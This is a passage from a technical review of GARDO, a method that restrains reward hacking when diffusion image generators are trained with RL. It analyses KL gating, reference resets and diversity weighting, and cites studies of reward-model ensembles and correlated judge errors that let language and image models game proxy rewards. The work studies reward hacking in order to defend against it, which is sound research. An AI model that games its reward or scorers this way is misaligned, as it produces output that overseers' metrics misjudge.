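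The same thing could happen with images. When all 24 images for a prompt have identical OCR scores, only Aesthetic and ImageReward distinguish them, and the division restores those differences to full strength. The parallel is limited because Li and colleagues used all-or-nothing rewards and their second reward was sometimes a deliberate loophole, whereas people do want attractive images. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* trains image generators on several rewards to reduce hacking, with a separate value estimator for each reward to limit interference. He and colleagues' baseline shows only that one simple weighted sum learns slowly, not that auxiliary scores don't belong in the reward.

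### Dropping the standard deviation

With a single reward, the same division inflates trivial differences between scores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an illusory advantage in *Pref-GRPO* and show that the update size is proportional to $1/\sigma_r$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation within the group.

An illusory advantage is different from a spurious reward. If an image of a ruined shopfront scores 1.0 among images scoring 0.5, its reward is spurious, and it would still be ahead without the division. Four equally good images that score 0.59 to 0.61 may all deserve their scores, but the division turns the small differences into strong preferences. He and colleagues blur this distinction by also using "illusory" for the samples their gate flags.

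Wang and colleagues replace the scores with win rates from a model that compares images in pairs. A group of 24 images requires 276 comparisons, which He and colleagues consider too computationally demanding. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates spread the images out, so a small bias in the scorer matters less. However, if the comparison model ranks four near-identical images consistently, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the best image gets an advantage of 1.34. Four evenly spaced scores would give it the same advantage, however close together they were. The benefit must therefore come mainly from more reliable comparisons of similar images. Wang and colleagues' method, Pref-GRPO, improved the overall score on their own benchmark by 5.84 percentage points.

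He and colleagues instead remove the division and use the reward minus the group average. Without a KL penalty, this change recovered 13% of the HPSv3 loss on OCR and 6% on GenEval, and 40% and 29% of the PickScore loss, respectively. It therefore helps a little and requires almost no extra work, but it can't account for most of GARDO's advantage.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) agree in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* that removing the division is insufficient. They raise the size of the advantage to a power above one, which shrinks small leads relative to large ones. With a power of two, a lead of 0.1 counts a hundred times as much as a lead of 0.01. This suppresses noise, but it favors large spurious leads as much as large real ones.

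The division also complicates the comparison with uniform KL. Write $\Delta$ for an image's reward minus the group average. Then

$$\Delta - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}} = \sigma_r\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma_r} - \frac{\beta}{\sigma_r}\, D_{\text{KL}}\right).$$

If the standard deviation is 0.2, a penalty of 0.01 without dividing by the standard deviation has the same relative strength as 0.05 with the division. He and colleagues' uniform KL runs omit the division, so their penalty of $\beta = 0.01$ may have been stronger than it looks. It is unclear whether the GARDO runs also omit it, because the text recommends removing it but the pseudocode keeps it.

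*CANDOR* (2026) finds that Flow-GRPO's code, unlike the published formula, divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. GARDO builds on Flow-GRPO, and if He and colleagues kept that part of the code, their comparison removed a scale shared by all prompts and so provides little evidence about illusory advantages within a group.

### Weighting advantages by diversity

To discourage the model from making the same picture repeatedly, GARDO measures how far each image is from its nearest neighbour in the group. With $e_i$ for the DINOv3 features of image $i$,

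$$d_i = \min_{j \neq i}\big(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\big), \qquad A_i^{\text{shaped}} = \begin{cases} A_i\, d_i & \text{if } A_i > 0,\\ A_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An image with a close neighbour gets a small $d_i$. The rule applies only to positive advantages, so the policy gains nothing from producing strange images that score badly. The rule multiplies the advantage, so developers don't have to balance a separate diversity bonus against the reward.

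The published formula usually shrinks the advantages of varied images, although He et al. describe it as amplifying them. The original model's diversity of 21.84 must be a distance of about 0.22 multiplied by 100, because the average of these distances cannot exceed 2. The distance from an image to its nearest neighbour, $d_i$, is at most its average distance to the other images, so it will typically be below 0.22. An advantage of 1.29 would then shrink to about 0.28 or less, while negative advantages stay at full strength. Unless the code rescales the distances, the weighting also makes the KL penalty on flagged images several times stronger relative to their reward.

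This may explain why the diversity weighting improved quality as well as diversity. Adding it to the gate and resets raised HPSv3 from 9.22 to 9.75 on OCR and from 8.61 to 9.27 on GenEval. Diversity on GenEval rose from 19.98 to 24.95, above the original model's level. He et al. say that the gate and resets alone do not harm the unseen metrics on OCR, but without the diversity weighting, HPSv3 and diversity both ended clearly below their starting values.

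The gate and resets together accounted for 63% to 74% of full GARDO's HPSv3 gain over the unpenalised runs, depending on the task and on whether the unpenalised run used the division. The diversity weighting accounted for the rest.

A small demonstration suggests that diversity weighting can produce new skills. He and colleagues trained a three-layer network on a mixture of clusters, one of which had a tenth of the others' probability density under the reference model. Ordinary RL with a weak KL penalty collapsed onto too few clusters, and a strong penalty kept the reward low. Diversity weighting alone found the rare cluster. It is therefore a plausible reason that GARDO got better at counting ten objects, though He and colleagues did not run the counting test without it.

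### Resetting the reference model

GARDO resets the reference model to the current policy when the KL loss exceeds $10^{-4}$ or after 100 steps, whichever comes first. The OCR run therefore included at least six resets and the GenEval run at least twenty, and the penalty was zero immediately after each one.

Each reset accepts whatever the policy has become, including any hacking it has already learned. A mathematical result from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how drift accumulates. With uniform KL, suppose the policy reaches its optimum before every reset. Each round multiplies an image's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\tilde R(x)/\beta}$, so after $k$ rounds

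$$\pi^k(x) \propto e^{k\tilde R(x)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x).$$

This is the optimum for a single run with a penalty of $\beta/k$. With $\beta = 0.04$ and twenty rounds, the effective penalty is 0.002. A proxy lead of 0.1 would multiply an image's odds by about 12 after the first round and by about $5 \times 10^{21}$ after the twentieth. Real training falls far short of the optimum in 100 steps, so the formula greatly overstates the drift in GARDO's runs. But it shows that resets change the KL penalty from a limit on total distance to something closer to a limit on distance per round. GARDO's gate weakens the limit further by exempting most images.

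### Do resets lead to more reliable rewards?

Ackermann and colleagues found that resets can reduce reward hacking, although the reasoning above suggests they should make it worse. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using a large "gold" reward model as the true reward, much as Coste and colleagues did. The table shows how often the gold model scored the trained model's summary above a reference summary.

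| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

A weaker penalty alone did not explain the gains. No fixed $\beta$ matched the resets. Lowering $\beta$ to $\beta/2$, $\beta/3$ and so on in successive rounds beat a fixed penalty but did not match the resets either. This schedule has the same theoretical optimum as the resets, so the difference must come from the path training takes.

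Ackermann and colleagues' explanation is that resets lead the policy to flatter regions, where small changes to the model's weights barely affect the reward. They argue that rewards are more accurate there. Suppose that true quality changes gradually, so that two outputs no more than $\delta$ apart differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$. If the proxy scores of two such outputs differ by more than $K$, and $K$ is larger than $L\delta$, the proxy must be wrong about that pair. The resulting error in predicting preferences is at least

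$$2\big(\text{sigmoid}(K) - \text{sigmoid}(L\delta)\big)^2\, P,$$

where $P$ is the probability that the policy produces such a pair. A policy in a flat region rarely does.

In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the reward rose quickly after each reset, and the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the reward changes with the weights, spiked. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm and the reward model's errors fell together. The next round then started with a more accurate reward.

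They also penalised the gradient norm directly, with no KL penalty. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, this beat both a fixed KL penalty and resets at every model size. Resets did slightly better than the fixed penalty with 0.5 billion parameters, slightly worse with 1.5 billion, and clearly worse with 3 billion (49.2% for resets, 52.8% for the fixed penalty).

The theory partly fits image generators. It assumes continuous outputs and a Gaussian policy, which describes Flow-GRPO's noisy steps better than a language model's choice of words. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) also reduces reward hacking in image generators by perturbing both inputs and parameters to flatten the reward landscape. But the theory assumes a smooth proxy, whereas OCR and GenEval scores jump when a letter or an object changes.

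GARDO's reset schedule is a bigger problem for the flatness explanation, but doesn't rule it out. Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient norm falls substantially only after the reward has stopped rising, and that longer rounds gave better results. They usually reset every 200 steps. GARDO resets after at most 100, and sooner if the policy is moving quickly, so most of its rounds probably end before the gradient norm has fallen much.

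### The missing comparisons

He et al. tested GARDO without its diversity weighting, but they did not test the gate and the resets separately. Their uniform KL runs had neither, so the advantage of "gate and resets" over uniform KL could come from either one. It could also come from a weaker penalty, since GARDO's average KL coefficient is about 0.004 and the lowest non-zero uniform coefficient they tested is 0.01.

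A run that penalises a random tenth of the images would show whether it matters which images the gate selects. Because the KL term enters the loss linearly, penalising a random tenth with $\beta = 0.04$ has the same average effect as penalising every image with $\beta = 0.004$. If the random run, with the same resets, also reached 0.95 on GenEval with an HPSv3 of about 8.6, the auxiliary reward models would have contributed nothing. Two more runs, one with the gate and a fixed reference and the other with uniform KL and resets, would separate the other two explanations.

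Two results suggest that a weak uniform penalty would do fairly well. *dFlowGRPO* found that a light one barely slowed GenEval training. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter image generator on several rewards at once and found that a uniform penalty of only 0.001 reduced early hacking of scorers such as PickScore and HPSv2. The penalty also raised the final score on GenEval2, a separate composition benchmark, without lowering any of the other final rewards.

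The direct evidence for the gate is a set of flagged images with high proxy scores and very low scores on unseen rewards. These images confirm that the gate finds some images worth restraining, but the evidence is partly circular because the gate selects images that Aesthetic and ImageReward rank low. A fairer check would be to have people, or a scorer outside the gate, compare flagged images with unflagged ones that have the same proxy score.

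The project page by He and colleagues adds no further ablations, and neither do later papers. Sun, Wang and colleagues discuss GARDO but compare their own method with DanceGRPO. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* mentions GARDO mainly to criticise the added complexity of such methods.

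## What disagreement among off-the-shelf reward models can and cannot detect

No published experiment compares GARDO's gate with a random one, so we cannot tell from the training runs whether the auxiliary reward models identify the right images to penalise. The arithmetic of the uncertainty score $U$ and tests of the reward models are better evidence of what the gate can detect.

### Damage outside the proxy's scope

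He et al. designed the gate for defects that the proxy misses but the auxiliaries detect, such as noise behind legible lettering. Their results suggest that both auxiliaries, Aesthetic and ImageReward, respond to such defects, at least on average. Without a KL penalty, both scores ended below the original model's on OCR, on GenEval and on GenEval with the DiffusionNFT algorithm, where Aesthetic fell furthest, from 5.07 to 4.23. But the two scores can move in opposite directions, as they did after 1,200 steps of DiffusionNFT with uniform KL, when Aesthetic had dropped to 4.55 and ImageReward had risen from 0.83 to 0.89. The gate averages the two scorers' win rates, so opposite changes partly cancel.

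The gate also has to identify individual images in a group of 24, which is harder than detecting a falling average. He et al. show examples of flagged images but report no detection rate against human labels, so we don't know what share of the flagged images people would call spoiled, or what share of the spoiled images the gate missed.

Whether an auxiliary reward model can detect hacking also depends on the proxy. When Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on an object detector or on a model that checks images against prompts, the Aesthetic score got worse. When they trained it on HPS, the Aesthetic score rose with the reward, even though the images matched their prompts less well. HPS and Aesthetic both build on CLIP models, and both tend to score vivid pictures highly. Aesthetic is therefore a plausible check when the proxy is OCR or GenEval, but a poor one when it is HPSv2, as in GARDO's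 experiment with Flux.1-dev. In that experiment, ImageReward would have to provide most of the useful warning.

### A test with 202 pairs of images

Nearly all scorers miss some defects. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, with both images in a pair made from the same prompt. One image was clean and the other had visible structural artefacts, such as distorted objects or duplicated limbs. They checked which image each scorer rated higher.

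| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic (GARDO auxiliary) | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward (GARDO auxiliary) | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

Aesthetic got 84 right, which is worse than chance, since random guessing would score that low or lower only about 1% of the time. HPS and DeQA did no better than chance. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS scored the flawed image higher than the clean one (0.29 versus 0.23), and the detector gave both 0.9.

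If the errors of GARDO's two auxiliaries were independent, both would favour the flawed image in about 18% of pairs ($118/202 \times 62/202$), or 36 of the 202. Hong and colleagues don't report how often both were wrong, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 31%.

A different calculation does not assume independence. Suppose a group contains only the two images of a pair and the proxy scores them equally, as the object detector did in 143 cases. If both auxiliaries score the clean image higher, the flawed one has the higher $U$ and the gate flags it. If both score the flawed image higher, the gate flags the clean one. If they split, the two images have equal $U$ and the gate can do no better than chance. Its accuracy is then roughly the average of the two scorers' accuracies, 42% for Aesthetic and 68% for ImageReward, which is 55%. ImageReward alone would be more accurate, so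 adding Aesthetic makes the gate worse on this kind of defect.

These figures don't carry over directly to GARDO's runs. An image's win rate there depends on its rank in a group of 24, which a test on pairs cannot measure. The gate is also meant to catch images that the proxy overrates, but these pairs weren't chosen by proxy score. Finally, the defects in these pairs are bent tennis rackets and extra limbs, while those in the OCR runs are noise and blurred backgrounds, and Aesthetic may be much better at detecting blur than extra limbs.

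### A scorer built for the blind spot

ArtifactReward shows that the images contain the information needed to find these defects. It prompts an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to answer whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

Hong and colleagues tuned only the question, not the model's weights. In each round, a language model examined the mistakes made with the current question on labelled images and proposed rewordings, and the best versions went through to the next round. The final question lists things to look for, including odd lighting and badly blended objects, with an instruction to ignore deliberate styles. The tuning needed only about 200 images. Hong and colleagues do not report whether these overlap with the 202 test pairs, so the 80% accuracy may be somewhat inflated.

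Combining ordinary rewards did not remove the blind spot. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro on HPS and the object detector together, then added ArtifactReward as a third reward. GPT-4o judged the results on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some world knowledge.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B model | Aesthetic quality, 1B | Realism, 7B model | Aesthetic quality, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
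| None (original model) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Detector | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| HPS + detector | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS + detector + ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

The two-reward mixture beat either reward alone on realism, but its images were still over-saturated and had malformed objects. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the mixture barely improved on the realism of the original. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism by 0.08 to 0.10 and lowered the aesthetic rating by about as much. That trade-off fits the test of pairs, where the Aesthetic scorer more often scored the flawed image higher.

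GARDO could use ArtifactReward as an auxiliary instead of a reward. By the calculation for pairs, replacing Aesthetic with it would raise the gate's accuracy on structural defects from about 55% to 74%. But GARDO would then have to run a 7-billion-parameter model on every training image, and the added computation would no longer be negligible.

### Why several reward models make the same mistake

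Earlier research on language models found that reward models can share blind spots. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) asked whether reward models would make more varied mistakes if they differed from the start of pre-training. Most ensembles, including Coste and colleagues', vary only the fine-tuning seed, so every member inherits the same pre-trained model.

They pre-trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each one five times, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, acting as a helpful assistant and writing factually accurate summaries.

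The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when choosing outputs. On the Reddit and assistant tasks, two reward models with different pre-training seeds chose different outputs as the best of 16 candidates more than half the time. Reward models that shared a pre-training seed also overestimated some of the same outputs.

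Varying the pre-training seed therefore made a better ensemble. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data. With the largest reward models, summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat the untuned policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 85.3% for a single model. In RL, the judge's score sometimes fell while the training reward rose. This was most common with single reward models, and with ensembles that varied the pre-training seed it happened only for the smallest reward models.

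Several hacks persisted despite the ensemble. Assistants trained on it wrote about half their answers as lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less room for error. Policies trained on individual members of the ensemble showed the same behaviors.

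Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline answers but underestimate it far from the training data. For example, annotators slightly preferred longer summaries, and every reward model in an ensemble can learn that preference and extend it to lengths no annotator saw. This undermines half of the reasoning behind GARDO's gate. Strong disagreement may well mean that an image is unlike the scorers' training data, but the scorers can also agree on such an image.

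GARDO's scorers vary more than the members of any of these ensembles. Aesthetic builds on CLIP, while ImageReward builds on BLIP, a different image-and-text model. The two learned from different kinds of human judgement, and OCR uses no preference data. That variety should help, but evidence from language models suggests it guarantees less than one might expect.

### Counting independent opinions

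*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed, so choosing more accurate reward models may not make their errors more independent.

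Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and 100 people had labelled each item. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have failed on fewer than one. When the nine agreed unanimously, they were right 91% of the time.

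*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their training seed, and an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models therefore reduces shared errors, in line with the results on pre-training seeds, but a good deal of overlap remains.

If the errors of GARDO's two auxiliaries had a correlation of 0.24, the two would be equivalent to 1.6 independent scorers, and the estimated share of pairs in which both score the flawed image higher would rise from 18% to 23%. These correlations come from judges of text, so they are only a rough guide to GARDO's image scorers, whose errors may be less correlated.

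Even a large panel has a limit that no statistic can overcome, as Afrin and Shihab prove. Write judge $j$'s score for an image as

$$r_j = q + c + u_j,$$

where $q$ is the image's true quality, $c$ is an error that all the judges share and $u_j$ is that judge's own error. Now lower $q$ by any amount and raise $c$ by the same amount. Every score stays exactly as it was, so nothing calculated from the scores can distinguish an excellent image from one that all the judges overrate. GARDO's $U$ is calculated entirely from scores. An image that beats 90% of its group on all three scorers gets $U = 0$ in either case.

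Only outside information, such as human judgement or an exact check of the answer, can separate the two. Another learned judge is a weak substitute. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

### Good images that look suspicious

Disagreement also arises when nothing is wrong, because the scorers measure different things. According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), ImageReward's annotators rated how well images matched their prompts, how faithfully they were rendered and whether they were harmless, so it gives more weight to the match with the prompt than PickScore does. Aesthetic never receives the prompt, so if a user asks for something plain, it will score a perfect response as it would any dull picture.

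Suppose the prompt is "a plain white sign reading NO PARKING against a grey wall", and the policy generates five images. The scores below are invented, with win rates in brackets.

| Image | OCR (proxy) | Aesthetic | ImageReward | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sign as requested, text correct | 1.0 (0.8) | 4.2 (0.0) | 1.0 (0.4) | 0.6 |
| Ornate sign, one letter wrong | 0.9 (0.6) | 5.6 (0.8) | 1.2 (0.6) | −0.1 |
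| Sign at sunset, two letters wrong | 0.8 (0.4) | 5.4 (0.6) | 1.3 (0.8) | −0.3 |
| Blurred sign, three letters wrong | 0.7 (0.2) | 4.6 (0.2) | 0.2 (0.0) | 0.1 |
| Sign on a busy street, four letters wrong | 0.6 (0.0) | 4.9 (0.4) | 0.6 (0.2) | −0.3 |

The gate flags the only image that matches the user's request. It would do so even if ImageReward ranked the plain sign first, because that image's $U$ would drop to 0.4 but remain the highest in the group. The reward would still favour drawing plain signs when people request them, but the gate would restrain the policy from learning to do so.

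Scorers that do receive the prompt can make the same mistake. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used a language model to rewrite ordinary image captions so that they requested unattractive qualities, such as poor lighting or smudged detail. They compared an image that followed the rewritten prompt with a conventional one made from the original caption. In one example, the rewritten prompt requested a noisy, low-quality picture without background detail. HPSv3 scored both images against that prompt, giving 0.17 to the one that followed it and 11.56 to the conventional one. It gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while polished AI images typically score 10 to 15.

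Guo and colleagues trace part of this bias to the training data. HPSv3 was trained only on pairs on which annotators agreed almost unanimously, so unusual tastes had little chance to influence it. Their argument concerns artistic freedom, but it also implies that a gate will raise more false alarms for users who request bleak, crude or minimal images than for users who request sunsets.

Chance produces high values of $U$ as well. Suppose all the images in a large group are equally good and the three scorers rank them in unrelated orders. The proxy win rate is then roughly uniform between 0 and 1, and so is each auxiliary win rate. For thresholds $t$ of at least 0.5, the probability of exceeding $t$ is

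$$P(U > t) = \tfrac{2}{3}(1-t)^3.$$

About one image in a hundred would have a $U$ above 0.75, the value for the ruined shopfront in the earlier batch of ten, and roughly one in five groups of 24 would contain at least one such image. One image in ten would exceed about 0.47. Real scorers agree more than this on most groups, but the calculation shows why a high $U$ needs checking against human labels before anyone treats it as evidence of a spurious reward.

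### A quota instead of an alarm

The gate flags a fixed share $k$ of each group, at first two or three images in 24, so every flag is a false alarm when all 24 are sound. If 12 are spoiled, at least nine of those go unflagged, however good the auxiliary reward models are. In general, when a share $h$ of the images is spoiled, the gate can catch at most a fraction $k/h$ of the spoiled images.

As noted earlier, GARDO adjusts $k$ using the batch's average $U$, which depends only on ties. In a batch of $B$ images, each pair that ties on the proxy costs one win, which lowers one image's win rate by $1/B$ and the batch's average by $1/B^2$. If the proxy has $T$ tied pairs and the auxiliaries have none, then

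$$\text{mean}(U) = -\frac{T}{B^2}.$$

The table shows what happens as a policy masters text rendering. It assumes that the imperfect images all have different OCR scores.

| Images with perfect text, out of 24 | Average $U$ | Highest possible $U$ for one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| 6 | −0.03 | 0.75 |
| 12 | −0.11 | 0.50 |
| 18 | −0.27 | 0.25 |
| 24 | −0.48 | 0.00 |

The rule therefore narrows the gate as accuracy improves. A temporary drop in accuracy can widen it again, even if the scores are as trustworthy as before.

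Counting a tie as half a win would not fix the rule, because the average would then be zero for every proxy. A useful signal would have to depend on the spread of $U$ or on its highest values. For instance, the average $U$ of the flagged images would rise if the images the proxy ranks highest became the ones the auxiliaries rank lowest.

The last column of the table shows a separate effect, which depends on how many images in the group are perfect. When only one is perfect, its high proxy win rate clearly distinguishes it from the rest. When 18 of the 24 are perfect, all the proxy win rates lie between 0 and 0.25, so the auxiliaries largely determine which images get flagged. Some flagged images will have misspelt text and a negative advantage, and training would already be making those rarer.

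When all 24 images have perfect text, every proxy win rate is zero and $U$ is minus the average auxiliary win rate. The gate then picks the images that Aesthetic and ImageReward rank lowest. That may be a reasonable way to find the worst pictures, but it no longer measures disagreement with the proxy, which scores all the images equally. Equal scores also give every image an advantage of zero, so there is no reward advantage to restrain.

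These results follow from the published formula and pseudocode. An implementation that breaks ties or calculates the average differently would behave differently.

### Training selects for flaws that no scorer marks down

A detector that finds most spoiled images in a fixed collection may do much worse during training, because the policy keeps changing what it produces. The gate misses any flaw that raises the proxy score without lowering the auxiliary scores, so images with that flaw keep their full reward and become more common.

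Suppose nine-tenths of the policy's initial exploits of the proxy spoil the image in a way the auxiliaries detect, and one-tenth in a way they don't. Measured on this mix, the gate would look 90% effective. But if the gate slows the growth of the detectable kind to 10% per round while the undetectable kind grows by 50%, the two will be about equally common after seven rounds. After 14, undetectable exploits will outnumber the others by more than eight to one. These growth rates are invented, but undetectable exploits will eventually dominate at any rates if they keep growing faster than detectable ones.

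Searching harder for high scores makes this worse. Afrin and Shihab analyse a simpler case, in which a system generates $K$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest average score from a panel of judges. If the judges' average error has a standard deviation of $s$ and no heavy tails, the winner's expected overestimate is at most

$$s\sqrt{2\log K},$$

apart from any constant bias. This limit is 2.5 standard deviations for 24 candidates and 5.3 for a million. Adding judges shrinks $s$ only to the extent that their errors cancel, so the shared part remains available to the search. The guarantee may not hold at all in RL, where the policy learns from the scores and moves towards whatever earned them.

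GARDO is less exposed to this than a method that trains on the ensemble's combined score. The policy in *Helping or Herding?* earned reward for outputs that all five reward models overrated, whereas GARDO's policy earns nothing for scoring well on Aesthetic or ImageReward. Its reward therefore doesn't encourage it to exploit those models' weaknesses, such as a bias toward saturated colour, unless the proxy shares them. Only the KL penalty favours undetectable exploits, because it penalises detectable ones more.

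The same blind spots affect the evaluation, because GARDO's quality metrics include both auxiliaries. Hong and colleagues did not test two of the other metrics, PickScore and HPSv3, on the 202 pairs, but they did test the older HPS, which performed at chance. If training with GARDO produced more malformed hands and duplicated objects, the published scores might not show it. Scoring the finished models' images with ArtifactReward, or having people inspect them, would check this directly without further training.

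## What a KL penalty does to a sample once it is flagged

Even if a gate flags exactly the right images, how training should treat them is still an open question. Under GARDO, the proxy reward still pushes a flagged image's probability up while the KL penalty pulls it back, and the net effect depends on how well the unflagged images score.

### The best policy under a perfect gate

He and colleagues give the optimal policy for a penalty on every sample, but not for a gated one. The gated case has a simple solution if the reference model and the flagged set $S$ stay fixed. Suppose $S$ contains every image with a spurious score and no others. The policy then maximises

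$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,\tilde R(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_{x \in S} \pi(x) \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

At the optimum, no shift of probability between images can raise this total. Unflagged images carry no penalty, so all the probability outside $S$ goes to the highest-scoring ones. Call their score $R^*$. Making a flagged image slightly more common gains its reward but costs $\beta \log(\pi(x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x))$ for the extra copies, plus a further $\beta$ because the price also rises on the existing copies. This net gain must equal $R^*$, which gives

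$$\pi(x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\tilde R(x) - R^*}{\beta} - 1\right) \quad \text{for } x \in S.$$

The formula holds as long as the flagged images' total probability stays below 1. Beyond that point, the policy produces nothing but flagged images.

Suppose the reference model makes ruined shopfronts with perfect lettering 2% of the time, each one gets a spurious score of 1.0, and $\beta = 0.04$.

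| Best unflagged score | Ruined images, relative to the reference model | Share of the policy's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.37 times | 0.7% |
| 0.95 | 1.3 times | 2.6% |
| 0.90 | 4.5 times | 9% |
| 0.80 | 50 times (the maximum possible) | 100% |

Training makes ruined images more common whenever their score exceeds the best honest score by more than $\beta$. The gate therefore works when honest images can score nearly as well as spurious ones. This is plausible for OCR, because an attractive storefront can also have perfect lettering. It is less certain for a neural scorer such as HPSv2, which may give garish images scores that no natural-looking picture can match.

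A gate works better than a uniform KL penalty when honest images can score as high as ruined ones. Suppose 2% of the reference model's images are ruined but score 1.0, 5% are good and score 1.0, and the rest score 0.5. A uniform penalty lets both top-scoring groups grow by the same factor, so ruined images end up as 2/7 (29%) of the output. With the gate, they make up only 0.7%, because the good images can increase without restraint and displace them. If all the honest images score 0.8 instead, the gate does worse, with ruined images making up 100% of the output compared with 75% under the uniform penalty.

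### How GARDO departs from the ideal case

GARDO doesn't flag a fixed set of images, because an image's $U$ depends on the rest of its group. If GARDO flags one kind of ruined image half the time, the average coefficient for that kind is 0.02, and a lead of 0.1 over the best honest image multiplies the ruined image's probability by 55 instead of 4.5.

GARDO also applies the penalty to each noise-removal step, while the formula applies it to finished images. He and colleagues start every image in a group from the same noise, so all 24 images share the input to the first step. Penalising that step for two or three flagged images restrains it for the whole group. In later steps the images diverge, and the penalty becomes more specific to the flagged ones.

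Resetting the reference compounds changes in how common a flagged image is, whether they are decreases or increases. If training reached the optimum before each reset, a factor of 0.37 would become 0.14 after two rounds, and a factor of 4.5 would become 20. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation, which changes the effective strength of the penalty. With a standard deviation of 0.2, $\beta = 0.04$ acts like 0.008, so a reward lead of only 0.008 is enough for a flagged image to become more common.

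The formula also assumes that training only redistributes probability among images the reference model can already make. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue that training a flow model on preferences often changes the paths from noise to image instead, which can produce images the reference model would not. They prove that a small training step has this effect if it moves a finished image in any direction off the surface formed by the reference model's images. They single out OCR as a risky reward because it ignores whether the rest of the image is valid.

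Han and colleagues study training on pairs of preferred and rejected images rather than GRPO, and accept that leaving the original model's range can help if that model is weak. A model that almost never draws ten objects has to change a lot to learn how. But under a gated penalty, nothing pulls unflagged images back if they drift too far.

### Why the unflagged samples converge

The formula agrees with the proof by Jena and colleagues that, without a penalty, a policy trained on a neural scorer will tend to collapse onto the highest-scoring images it can make. With OCR, many images tie for the top score, so the path of training determines how the policy divides its probability among them.

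Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show why that path tends to favour whichever output is already common. They treat each possible output as a separate option with its own adjustable weight. If $p_i$ is the probability of output $i$ and $a_i$ its advantage, then training to raise the average reward changes the ratio between two outputs at the rate

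$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

When two outputs have the same positive advantage, the more common one's lead grows, because the policy samples it more often and so reinforces it more. Suppose a policy makes one good picture 2% of the time, an equally good one 1% of the time, and a worthless one the rest of the time. By the time the worthless picture has fallen to 1%, the equation implies that the first good picture is about 50 times as common as the second. A real generator shares its weights across all images, so the numbers would differ, but the feedback would still favour common images.

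Sinha and colleagues remove this feedback by dividing each output's reward by how often that output appears in the group. In a simple grid world with several equally good destinations, a policy trained with ordinary GRPO went mostly to one, while a policy trained with the modified version reached them all. For images, a program would have to decide which ones count as the same, because no two are identical. GARDO's diversity weighting avoids that decision by using distances between images.

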